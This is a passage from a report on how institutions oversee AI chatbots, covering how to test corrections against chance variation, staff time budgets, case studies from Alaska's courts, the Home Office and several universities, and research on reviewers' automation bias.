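The office can test a corrected fixed answer within minutes, but it should test a corrected page in a new conversation after the nightly reading. It should repeat the test about a week later in case another old copy has turned up. The Georgia programme's guide *Editing Feedback* gives a similar example. After a complaint about course prerequisites, an administrator adds a fixed answer and corrects the source document on the same day, then schedules a check for similar problems eight days later.

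One right answer is weak evidence that a correction has worked, because generated answers vary. If the model still takes the old date from the PDF one time in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the error. Asking ten times reduces that chance to about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If the software stores and reuses its first reply, all ten answers will be the same, so the central team should switch off reuse for the test. They should then check once with it switched on, since that is how students will use the chatbot.

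Variation also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has affected other answers. A null run, in which staff repeat the test with nothing changed, shows how much answers vary by chance. At Argonne National Laboratory, Jiang and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of responses changed between runs of the same system. Under similar conditions, an office testing 20 nearby questions would see about five answers change on average, even if its correction had no effect on them. If the answers vary independently, six or more would change by chance 38% of the time, so six changes after the edit would not be strong evidence that the correction affected them. Nine or more would change by chance only about 4% of the time.

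A small office can test an edit without special software by asking the chatbot all the questions twice before the edit and once after it. The differences between the two earlier sets of answers serve as the null run, which shows how much answers change by chance. Staff should still read every answer that changed after the edit, because a wrong housing deadline needs correcting whether the edit or chance produced it.

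The overall score can stay almost the same even when many responses change. In one of Argonne's runs, 27 of 188 responses changed, but the overall rate shifted by just 0.016. This means 15 responses changed in one direction and 12 in the other.

Chance can also make a correction look more effective than it is. Suppose staff collect 40 questions that the chatbot got wrong last week, and it gets each of them wrong half the time. If they ask all 40 again without changing anything, the chatbot will answer about 20 correctly. Anyone who had made an edit in between would probably credit the edit. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the results after a change with those of the null run, not with the results that led them to choose the questions.

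### Two repairs at Argonne

The team applied this method to two faults that its software had diagnosed. Before starting, it chose 288 questions from real users to test a change to the chatbot's instructions, and 68 to test a new page of documentation.

The new instruction was meant to stop the chatbot from asking for unnecessary details. The researchers tested it with two language models and gave them the same passages in every run, so differences in the search could not affect the outcome.

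| Model | What the chatbot did | Original run | Null run | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Asked for more detail | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Failed to ask when it should have | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for more detail | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 | Failed to ask when it should have | 15 | 17 | 24 |

The instruction seems to have prevented 27 requests for detail with Claude Opus 4.8. Adding it removed 44, but 17 of those also disappeared in the null run, when nothing had changed. With GPT-5.6 the reduction was 31. The answers also became longer and cited more sources, so the model had not simply cut them short.

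The new instruction also led the chatbot to answer more often without asking which computer system the user meant, in five more cases with Claude Opus 4.8 and seven more with GPT-5.6. On these figures, the instruction does more harm than good if failing to ask is more than about five times as harmful as asking unnecessarily. At a university, an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds of a student's time, but a chatbot that fails to ask could give a part-time student the full-time refund deadline. The student accounts office might well reject such a change even if it reduces the total number of errors.

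It is also unclear why the instruction worked. Answers changed in the control set too, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that any change to the prompt might have had some of the same effect. To find out, they would need to test a placebo edit of similar size that doesn't mention asking for detail.

The other fault was a gap in the documentation. Users were asking about AI coding assistants, but the collection contained nothing about five of the tools. The team drafted a page, and the owner of that content approved it. When the researchers gave the page directly to the model, the share of relevant facts it used rose from 0.070 to 0.202, which was still only about a fifth. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 0.060, so the improvement came from the new page's content and not from the extra text.

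The researchers gave the page to the model and skipped the search, which might not have found the page. The 0.202 is therefore an upper limit on what users would see.

The team also added the page to an offline copy of the collection and scored the answers again. On the four questions the page was meant to answer, completeness rose from 0.118 to 0.299 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.098 to 0.173 with GPT-5.6. On the other 64 questions, it changed by less than 0.03. In the null run, completeness on the four questions changed by less than 0.01 with either model, so the gains are much larger than chance variation, though four questions is a very small sample.

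Faithfulness to the documents also rose, but this result is weaker for GPT-5.6. Its score rose from 0.594 to 0.762 with the new page, but fell to 0.512 in the null run, where nothing had changed. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that correctness improved, because one model's correctness score moved by 0.072 in the null run. The same caution should apply to GPT-5.6's faithfulness score, which moved by 0.082 in that run.

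Both experiments were single campaigns run offline. No change to the knowledge base had reached the live chatbot, so nobody yet knows how much the new page would improve the answers Argonne's users receive. A university can test the steps that Argonne has not, from publication through the index to a student's answer, by correcting one refund date, waiting for the nightly reading and asking its test questions again.

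## How much staff time oversight needs and what happens without it

Somebody in the student accounts office could need an afternoon to ask a chatbot twenty refund questions three times each and read every answer that changed. She has to do this in September, when students are queuing at her desk. Before it launches a chatbot, an institution can estimate how many hours of this work it will need.

### An illustrative weekly budget

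In this invented example, a university's chatbot gives 2,000 answers a week, 200 of them wrong, and an expert takes three minutes to check an answer. Checking all 2,000 would take 100 hours a week, the full-time work of nearly three people. Checking a 5% sample would take five hours but cover only about 10 of the wrong answers. Staff would probably notice a fault that affects dozens of answers, but they would miss most rarer faults.

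Reading the sample is less than half of the work. Someone has to diagnose each error, correct it and test the correction, and a second person has to approve it. Staff also need to check the source pages regularly. If the university has 260 of them and reviews each twice a year, staff have to check ten pages a week.

| Task | Ordinary week | Hours | First week of term, with a new fee rule | Hours |
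|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a 5% sample (3 minutes an answer) | 100 answers | 5 | 300 answers | 15 |
| Diagnose, correct and test (30 minutes an error) | 10 errors | 5 | 45 errors | 22.5 |
| Approve (6 minutes a correction) | 10 corrections | 1 | 45 corrections | 4.5 |
| Review source pages (15 minutes a page) | 10 pages | 2.5 | 40 pages | 10 |
| Total | | 13.5 | | 52 |

In the first week of term, students ask three times as many questions, the new rule raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, and staff have to check every page that mentions fees. The workload might be lighter, because many errors would share a cause. If one correction fixed 30 of the 45 errors, the total would fall to about 35 hours, still more than two and a half times the hours of an ordinary week.

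If nobody adds hours that week, the page reviews take 10 of the usual 13.5 hours. The remaining 3.5 hours are enough to read 70 of the 6,000 answers, with no time left to correct any. The staff who know the fee rule are also answering the phones that week.

Oversight ordinarily takes a modest amount of staff time. At Northwestern University, four people maintained the Canvas chatbot, which covered a single piece of software. Each spent about a day a month on it, or roughly seven hours a week combined.

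### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's courts underestimated how long their chatbot would take to build. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) explains probate, the process by which a court authorises someone to distribute a dead person's estate. The court system built it with LawDroid, a legal technology company, using a grant from the nonprofit National Center for State Courts (NCSC). *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said her team had expected to take three months and needed more than a year. NCSC confirms this and quotes its consultant Aubrie Souza, who told NBC News that the project had reached "well over a year and three months".

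Final testing took much of that time. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as in its final testing phase. The court released AVA in January 2026, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

Marz and Souza both attribute the delay to careful testing. Marz's reason is good, because a wrong answer about probate can damage someone's legal interests. But they were describing their own project, and other institutions should also treat the delay as a warning about their own estimates.

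The testing found serious faults. Team members put 91 questions to AVA, recorded each answer and judged its accuracy and clarity. Cyberjustice's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar with the developers, reports that AVA inferred incorrect legal principles. Runyon adds that its responses were inconsistent. AVA already drew on question-and-answer pairs that the team had taken from the court's guidance, and the team responded to the errors by vetting everything AVA could refer to. Such a knowledge base gives staff close control over what the model uses, but Cyberjustice notes that it takes more manual work than the method behind Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia that re-processes its sources automatically.

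After several rounds, the team cut the 91 test questions to 15. Court Leader's Advantage attributes the cut to refinement and does not mention a shortage of staff. The shorter list does take less staff time. If asking a question and judging the answer takes five minutes (an invented figure), 91 questions take more than seven and a half hours and 15 take an hour and a quarter. A small team can repeat the short test after every change, but it could miss a change that spoils the answer to one of the other 76 questions. It would therefore be sensible to run the full list before switching to a new model.

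In a second *Chatbots for justice* article, Runyon (2025) says Alaska's initial team included the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys. She reports that a first project commonly takes about 30% of each team member's time. If Alaska's team spent that share throughout, the planned three months would have required about five months of full-time work by one person, and the fifteen months or more that the project took would have required at least 22 months of such work.

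Users must read and agree to conditions before using AVA, the Alaska Court System's chatbot. According to the court's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot covers only probate in Alaska and may make mistakes, so users should check each answer against the court pages it links to. The court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organisations to audit the answers, but that wording does not commit anyone to a schedule. Until somebody reads the transcripts, much of the checking is left to people who have recently lost a relative and are asking because they do not know the procedure.

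### Two asylum tools at the Home Office

The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two AI tools in its casework. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about policy on particular countries. Only staff use these tools, but the search tool answers their questions as an institutional chatbot answers the public's.

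In October 2026, Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants to ban AI from immigration decisions, published the results of a six-month investigation. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* draws on ministers' letters and answers to two MPs, and on six freedom of information responses. It reports that subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the Home Office has no quality check on the text the search tool generates.

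The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many items it contains, so it matters little that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked, or 22%, failed. If the Home Office chose the 203 at random, the failure rate for all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. In the earlier pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. The two rates may reflect different standards, but Open Rights Group also says that checks in live use found a higher error rate than the pilot.

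So checking even this small sample revealed a serious problem, but it could not protect the claimants whose summaries nobody checked. The Home Office removed the faulty 9% during the pilot. In live use, a faulty summary goes to a caseworker, who will discover what is missing only if she compares it with the transcript. The summary was supposed to save her from reading that transcript closely. Claimants can't correct the summary either. Illingworth points out that they may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary, and Open Rights Group found that the Home Office still does not tell them when it has used AI.

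The search tool may be in a worse position, because the Home Office cannot know how often it is wrong if nobody checks its text. In the pilot, 5% of caseworkers lacked confidence in its accuracy, but a caseworker who trusts a wrong answer will not report a problem.

More checking would have taken little time compared with what the tools are supposed to save. EIN, a British information service on immigration law, reports that the Home Office estimated from the pilot that the summaries save 23 minutes a case and the policy search saves 37. Suppose, as an invented figure, that an expert needs half an hour to compare a summary with its transcript. Checking 0.3% of summaries would then take an average of about five seconds for each summary the tool produces. Checking 5% would take 90 seconds, leaving more than 21 of the 23 minutes. A shortage of experts might still make that difficult, because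 the tools save caseworkers' time, and the people qualified to check may be a different and much smaller group.

The Home Office says in its defence that a person always makes the decision. In a written answer to Parliament in April, Alex Norris, then the minister responding for the department, said that the summary tool followed the "Human in the Loop" principle and that caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). In October a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide claims and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy (repeated in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*). The department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

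This answers the charge that software decides asylum claims, but not the concern about checking, because a caseworker can make the decision herself and still base it on a summary that omits the threat her claimant described. The updated evaluations would be more useful if they reported how many faulty summaries caseworkers caught and how long that took. According to Bot Mutiny, Britain's border and immigration inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but will not confirm whether they will cover these tools.

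### New jobs at Georgia State University

The Home Office and Alaska cases show how much checking staff did, but reveal little about how experts and chatbot staff divide the work from week to week. For *Behind the Scenes* (2025), Bryer, Mata and colleagues interviewed three lecturers, four student support staff and two graduate teaching assistants who ran a chatbot for a large introductory science or technology course at Georgia State University. It texted students reminders and short quizzes, and answered their questions. Staff wrote the messages and the chatbot did not generate its own text, so nobody had to look for invented answers, but staff still had plenty of work.

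Most of the work came from changes to the course. A lecturer who moved a homework deadline also had to tell the support staff, or the chatbot would send students the old date. The team therefore met every week, for half an hour according to one staff member and about an hour according to a lecturer. If all nine members had attended for an hour a week over a 15-week semester, the meetings alone would have taken 135 person-hours. The team expected to meet less often after the pilot, first every two weeks and then monthly.

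Staff also had more work when two sections of the course had different syllabuses, because they had to make sure that each group of students got the right messages. One staff member said that in terms of workload the sections were "almost like two different classes". Staff who oversee a university-wide chatbot have the same difficulty when part-time students, doctoral students or students on visas have different rules.

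The university also hired a teaching assistant for the chatbot. She took quiz questions that lecturers had approved, wrote responses to wrong answers and entered both into the software. When students asked something the chatbot could not answer, a teaching assistant replied. Both lecturers and support staff trusted her because she knew the course and the software. For instance, if a lecturer told her that a topic would not be on the next test, she could keep it out of the chatbot's messages. Several staff also wanted a single senior colleague to coordinate communication with the lecturers.

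Agreeing on what the chatbot was for also took time. Lecturers thought weak mathematics was holding students back and wanted help with the subject, while support staff wanted to improve organisation and awareness of services. A tax office and a web team could similarly disagree over whether a chatbot should explain a rule fully or get people quickly to the right form.

The study is evidence that oversight takes work even when a chatbot seems simple to its users, but nine interviews at one university can't establish how many hours another institution will need. The participants were also enthusiasts who had chosen to join, so a department that had a chatbot imposed on it would probably find the work harder.

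### Hours saved and hours spent

Universities tend to advertise the time a chatbot saves. The University of Central Florida (UCF) credits its chatbot, Knightbot, with freeing about 12,000 hours of staff time since January 2023. Knightbot gives approved replies from a curated knowledge base and does not generate text. In an undated article, UCF reports that Knightbot had received more than 459,000 messages and resolves 85% of students' queries without human help.

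If the saving came from 85% of those messages, it amounts to a little under two minutes per message. That is plausible for questions that would otherwise have reached staff, but many of these would not have. The article describes them as questions whose answers may be on the university's website, so some students would have looked there, and others would not have asked.

UCF also describes the 12,000 hours as the equivalent of six full-time employees, which is true if they work for one year. At the article's average of 487 messages a day, Knightbot would have needed about two years and seven months to receive 459,000 messages. Over that period, 12,000 hours is the work of between two and three people.

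The article does not report how much time staff spent on Knightbot. More than 50 units now contribute to its knowledge base, up from six at the start. If 50 units had each spent an hour and three quarters a week on their answers throughout, their total would have nearly equaled the time saved. The real figure may be much lower, since most units joined later and some have answers that rarely change. UCF could find out by asking the units.

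Accounts of EVA, a chatbot that answers court employees' questions about procedures in Orange County, California, show a similar gap. NCSC's *Activating an AI-powered chatbot for staff training* calls the project "resource positive" and low maintenance, with existing staff monitoring its use and updating procedures. Yet the people who built EVA told Thomson Reuters that consolidating and updating the procedures took a lot of time and greatly affected EVA's accuracy. EVA may well save more staff time than it takes, but existing staff still have to spend time on its upkeep.

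A fair claim would subtract one from the other:

net hours saved = (enquiries avoided × hours per enquiry) − hours of checking, correcting and upkeep

In the invented budget, oversight takes 856 hours a year, spread over 48 ordinary weeks and four busy ones. If an ordinary enquiry takes staff four minutes, the chatbot has to prevent about 250 enquiries a week to break even, or one for every eight answers it gives in an ordinary week. Many chatbots could probably manage that. One that falls short may still be worth running for people who need an answer at midnight, but the institution should then budget for it as a service rather than count it as a saving.

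A chatbot often saves time for some staff while others have to check its answers. A call centre may save hours on calls, while the visa office, which never took many of those calls, spends hours checking answers. The institution can save time overall and still leave the visa office too little time to check answers properly.

### Fitting the work to the hours

If the budget shows more work than staff can do, the institution can reduce the number of subjects the chatbot covers. This reduces the work in every row of the table, from the answers in the sample to the pages that need reviewing. The Georgia State interviews suggest looking first at subjects where the rules differ from group to group, because each variation needs its own checks. The reduction may be smaller than expected, since Alaska's chatbot was limited to probate and still took more than a year. Neither case compares a narrow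 chatbot with a broad one, so it is uncertain how much time this saves.

Staff can also focus their reading on answers where mistakes would do the most harm. Runyon recommends checking a sample of responses periodically and reviewing higher-risk conversations more intensively. This advice comes from people who have built legal chatbots and isn't backed by measurements, but a simple calculation supports it. The five hours in the budget would be enough to read every answer about visas if there were no more than 100 a week. Reading 100 would leave no time for anything else, so it might be better to read 80 visa answers and 20 others.

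Neither method helps if staff don't actually get the hours. Runyon advises reserving at least 30% of one employee's time for building the knowledge base and evaluating answers, and 30% of another's for technical work. In a 37.5-hour week, the first share is about 11 hours, which is slightly less than the invented budget requires in an ordinary week and about a fifth of what it requires in the busy week. A manager should therefore reserve hours by the year and hold some back for the start of term. The evidence for protected time is again practitioners' judgement, supported by how highly the Georgia State staff valued having someone whose job was to look after the chatbot.

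Staff can save time by reviewing the most important pages often and the rest less often. Reviewing all 260 pages twice a year takes 130 hours, and a page that becomes wrong at a random moment stays wrong for three months on average. Suppose only 40 of the pages contain deadlines or fees. Staff could review those every two months and the other 220 once a year, which would take 115 hours. Errors would then last one month on average on the 40 pages and six months on the rest. This is worthwhile if the other pages cover subjects such as campus history and library etiquette, where errors do less harm.

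| Kind of page | When to review it |
|---|---|
| Deadlines and fees | Every two months, and before each term |
| Visas, benefits and other rules set outside the institution | Every three months, and whenever the rule changes |
| Procedures and forms | Every six months |
| Opening hours | Before each term and holiday |
| Background information | Once a year |

These intervals are suggestions, and an institution should shorten any that let too many errors through. The evidence for regular reviews is indirect. Ahmed and colleagues showed how readily models repeat outdated documents but did not test how often staff should check for them. The weekly meetings at Georgia State suggest that a message from whoever changes a rule is more useful than a frequent review, because it can arrive before the page goes out of date. Automatic re-reading cannot replace either. The software behind Beagle+ checks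 legal websites for changes every night, but if nobody has updated a page, it will find the old rule.

Software can help staff choose what to read. Beagle+ has a dashboard that flags possible errors for further evaluation, and the chatbot's accuracy rose from 70% in early trials to 99%. The improvement can't be attributed to the dashboard alone, because the developers also changed the model and improved the search, and legal experts reviewed more than 5,300 interactions, according to Cyberjustice. If each review took three minutes, the total would be about 265 hours, or seven weeks of one person's full-time work. Beagle+ is therefore evidence for combining automated flags with extensive expert reading, but it provides little evidence of how well the flags would work without that reading.

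Better flagging also creates more correction work. If software flags 70% of the wrong answers in the budget and 5% of the right ones, like the judge model in the earlier example, an expert who spends her five hours on 100 flagged answers will find about 61 errors instead of 10. At half an hour each, correcting them would take more than 30 hours, and the department has set aside five. The central team should group the flagged answers by subject and source page before sending them out, so that the fee office gets one request to fix its page instead of twenty complaints about the same date.

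## When reviewers lack expertise or trust the chatbot too readily

Wrong answers can get through even when a department gives reviewers all the time they need. Suppose a benefits chatbot drafts a reply telling a client that she need not report a cash gift from her sister, although the rules count the gift as income. A reviewer who joined last month may not know the rule. An experienced colleague may know it but miss the mistake because everything around it is correct. A third reviewer may notice the mistake but approve the draft anyway, because rejecting it means writing a new reply and she has forty more drafts to review.

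Failures to catch or stop a wrong answer all appear in the log as approvals, but they need different fixes. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule needs the policy manual or a colleague who does. One who knows the rule but doesn't notice the error needs a task that makes her compare the draft with the rule. One who notices the error but doesn't act needs time, an easy way to stop the draft, and a manager who won't penalize her for using it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight cover all three cases, but experiments can show how often each one happens.

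### Doctors who edited AI-drafted replies

Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this kind of review in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's dangerous diabetes complication as a stomach bug.

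In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. The average doctor missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A manager who counts edited drafts as evidence of careful checking would therefore overestimate how carefully staff check.

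Afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use.

Much of this probably applies to a university or benefits office, where staff also read fluent drafts that are mostly right and welcome anything that shortens the queue. The outdated vaccination advice is the same kind of error as quoting last year's refund deadline. The survey results are a reason not to treat reviewers' opinions of a chatbot's safety as a measurement of it.

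The two-thirds figure can't be applied directly to staff who check institutional chatbots. A clerk can look up a deadline in a minute, whereas a doctor has to recognise a blood clot from what a patient happens to mention. But the doctors had years of training in their subject, and a new clerk may not. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many errors they would have made writing replies themselves. The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

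### Caseworkers who saw wrong suggestions

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment much closer to the work of a benefits office. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people with social services, and asked each to answer 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions and got 49% right. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

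The suggestions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, but wrong ones lowered it sharply. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right without any suggestion, 73% with a correct one, and about 19% with a wrong one.

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 30%. Most caseworkers knew those answers, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the fall. Either they didn't notice that the suggestion conflicted with what they knew, or they lacked the confidence to overrule it. On hard questions, the control group got only 22% right, about what they would get by guessing, so few caseworkers could have caught an error on those questions, however closely they read.

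The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At their own desks, caseworkers could use the policy manual to help with hard questions, but they would first have to doubt the chatbot's suggestion enough to look.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, as *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, and later in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

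Some experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. This is a reason for institutions to test their own reviewers instead of assuming they are strongly biased. The survey's finding doesn't invalidate Biro and colleagues' results, because the doctors in that study were editing the kind of message they answer at work.

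### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer can also fail by changing a correct answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight as signal detection, a problem from psychology in which a person must tell a signal from noise. In chatbot review, a hit is a wrong answer that the reviewer catches, and a false alarm is a correct answer that the reviewer changes.

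Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also changes 5% of the right ones. (These figures are illustrative.)

| | 100 wrong answers | 900 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| She changes the answer | 60 (hits) | 45 (false alarms) |
| She leaves it alone | 40 (misses) | 855 |

If reviewers correct every wrong answer they catch, but also replace every right answer they mistakenly flag with a wrong one, users get 85 wrong answers instead of 100. Catching 60% of the errors reduces the total by only 15%, because reviewers fix 60 wrong answers but spoil 45 right ones (5% of 900).

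With a better chatbot, her review could do harm. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, she would remove 30 errors and add about 48. Her review breaks even when

*e* × *H* = (1 − *e*) × *F*

where *e* is the chatbot's error rate, *H* her hit rate and *F* her false-alarm rate. For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is 7.7%. Below that, she adds more errors than she removes, though her review could still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are more serious than the ones she makes. Some false alarms are also harmless changes of wording.

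False alarms can be very common when a right answer looks wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online participants check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. One figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Similarly, Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was always right still got 35% of the hard questions wrong.

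A reviewer's mistaken correction can also last longer than the chatbot's errors. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells a student on a six-week course that she has until 9 October to drop it. A clerk who knows only the full-term deadline changes the date to 12 November and saves the reply as a fixed answer. Every student on a six-week course who asks now gets the wrong date, and the log lists the answer as approved by a person.

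Requiring reviewers to attach the passage that supports a change is an obvious safeguard, but the extra work can lead them to miss more errors. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one wrong. These participants missed more errors than the others, but they also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An institution can get most of the safeguard's benefit by separating flagging from correcting. One click should be enough to stop a doubtful answer, so that reviewers can easily act on what they notice, and only publishing a replacement should require the passage.

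The law does little to encourage institutions to watch for false alarms. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's focus on automation bias could lead providers to design systems that encourage people to overcorrect, harming both the institution and the people the decisions affect.

### Why the last errors are the hardest to catch

When a chatbot improves, a sensible reviewer becomes less suspicious of it, and so she catches a smaller share of its errors. Signal detection theory can show by how much. In the version given in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the reviewer should change an answer only when the evidence against it is stronger than

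β* = (Pr(right) / Pr(wrong)) × (*V*ᵣ + *C*ᵣ) / (*V*ₑ + *C*ₑ).

Here β* is how many times more likely her evidence must be if the answer is wrong than if it is right for her to step in. *V*ᵣ is the value of leaving a right answer alone, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of changing one. *V*ₑ is the value of catching an error, and *C*ₑ is the cost of missing one. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the first fraction rises from 9 to 99, so her evidence must be 11 times as strong.

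A reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, known as *d*′, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the reviewer in the table, *H* is 60% and *F* is 5%, so *d*′ is 1.90. Those rates are the best she can do when the chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, if catching an error matters about 2.4 times as much as leaving a right answer alone. The next table keeps her *d*′ and that ratio the same and assumes she adjusts to a better chatbot.

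| Chatbot's error rate | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Share she catches | Errors she misses | Right answers she changes | Wrong answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60% | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 5% | 50 | 44% | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| 1% | 10 | 16% | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Users are still far better off with the 1% chatbot, but the reviewer now adds almost nothing to its accuracy. She is as diligent as before and still knows the rules, but most of the answers that look slightly odd to her are now right, so she lets them through.

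Fading attention could make this worse. Medical Economics reports that Biro and colleagues suggested the doctors may have suffered a "vigilance decrement" because most of their drafts were sound. They couldn't test the idea because every doctor saw the same mix of good and bad drafts.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply a rule from their instructions to see. Suppose a chatbot makes 50 spelling errors and 50 rule errors, and reviewers catch them at those rates, or about 57% overall. If the central team then eliminates 40 of the spelling errors, the reviewers will catch only about 40% of the remaining 60, even though they are working as well as before.

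### Showing the source passage

Human review improved accuracy in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI fact-checker to rate 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and people recruited online 75.1%, so letting them overrule it everywhere would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found.

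Showing raters only search results and quotations raised the average rater's accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the software's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Displays that also included the software's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but made raters less accurate when it was wrong, and the overall gain was no longer statistically significant.

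A reviewer has to see the chatbot's draft to approve it, but the software could show her the student's question and the retrieved passages first, and reveal the draft once she has read them. None of these studies tested that order on institutional chatbots.

Source passages can also mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin-disease questions, saw a chatbot's answer with its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

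Physicians resisted the chatbot's wrong advice more often when its sources didn't seem to support it. Those who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the chatbot's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The groups are small, and this is only a correlation because the physicians themselves judged which sources were supportive. It still suggests that an outdated page is especially dangerous to a reviewer, because it fully supports a wrong date in the chatbot's draft. The reviewer should check that the source passage matches the draft, is current and covers the student's situation.

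### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered before seeing the chatbot's answer, but they still abandoned some right answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their judgement in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make changes from right to wrong more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

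These results show that the method can fail, though they don't measure how much worse people would have done without it. It also helps an institution find out why a review failed, because the reviewer's first answer shows whether she knew the correct one. A clerk who writes "30 September" and then approves a draft with the same wrong date doesn't know the deadline. If she writes the correct date, 15 September, but approves a draft that says "30 September", she knew the deadline and either didn't compare the two dates or deferred to the chatbot. Software could flag the mismatch before she approves the draft. Because the method is slow, it makes most sense for visas, fees and other subjects where an error is serious.

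### Adding a second reviewer

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, individual raters who saw the evidence judged about 75% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly, while majority votes among several of them were right 84.5% of the time. Universities won't assign five people to each refund question, but they may be able to assign two to questions on high-stakes subjects.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and change 5% of right answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can change an answer alone, they catch 84% of errors but change almost 10% of right answers. If both must agree, they change only 0.25% of right answers but catch only 36% of errors. It is better to let either reviewer hold an answer and have the answer owner look up the rule before anyone changes it.

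Two reviewers' mistakes are usually related, however. Each error in Biro and colleagues' study fooled at least 13 of 20 doctors, so a second doctor would often have missed what the first one missed. A second reviewer is most useful if she knows something the first does not, as Caddy's supervisors did. She should also read the draft before she learns what the first reviewer decided, or she may defer to that decision.

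### Training and warnings

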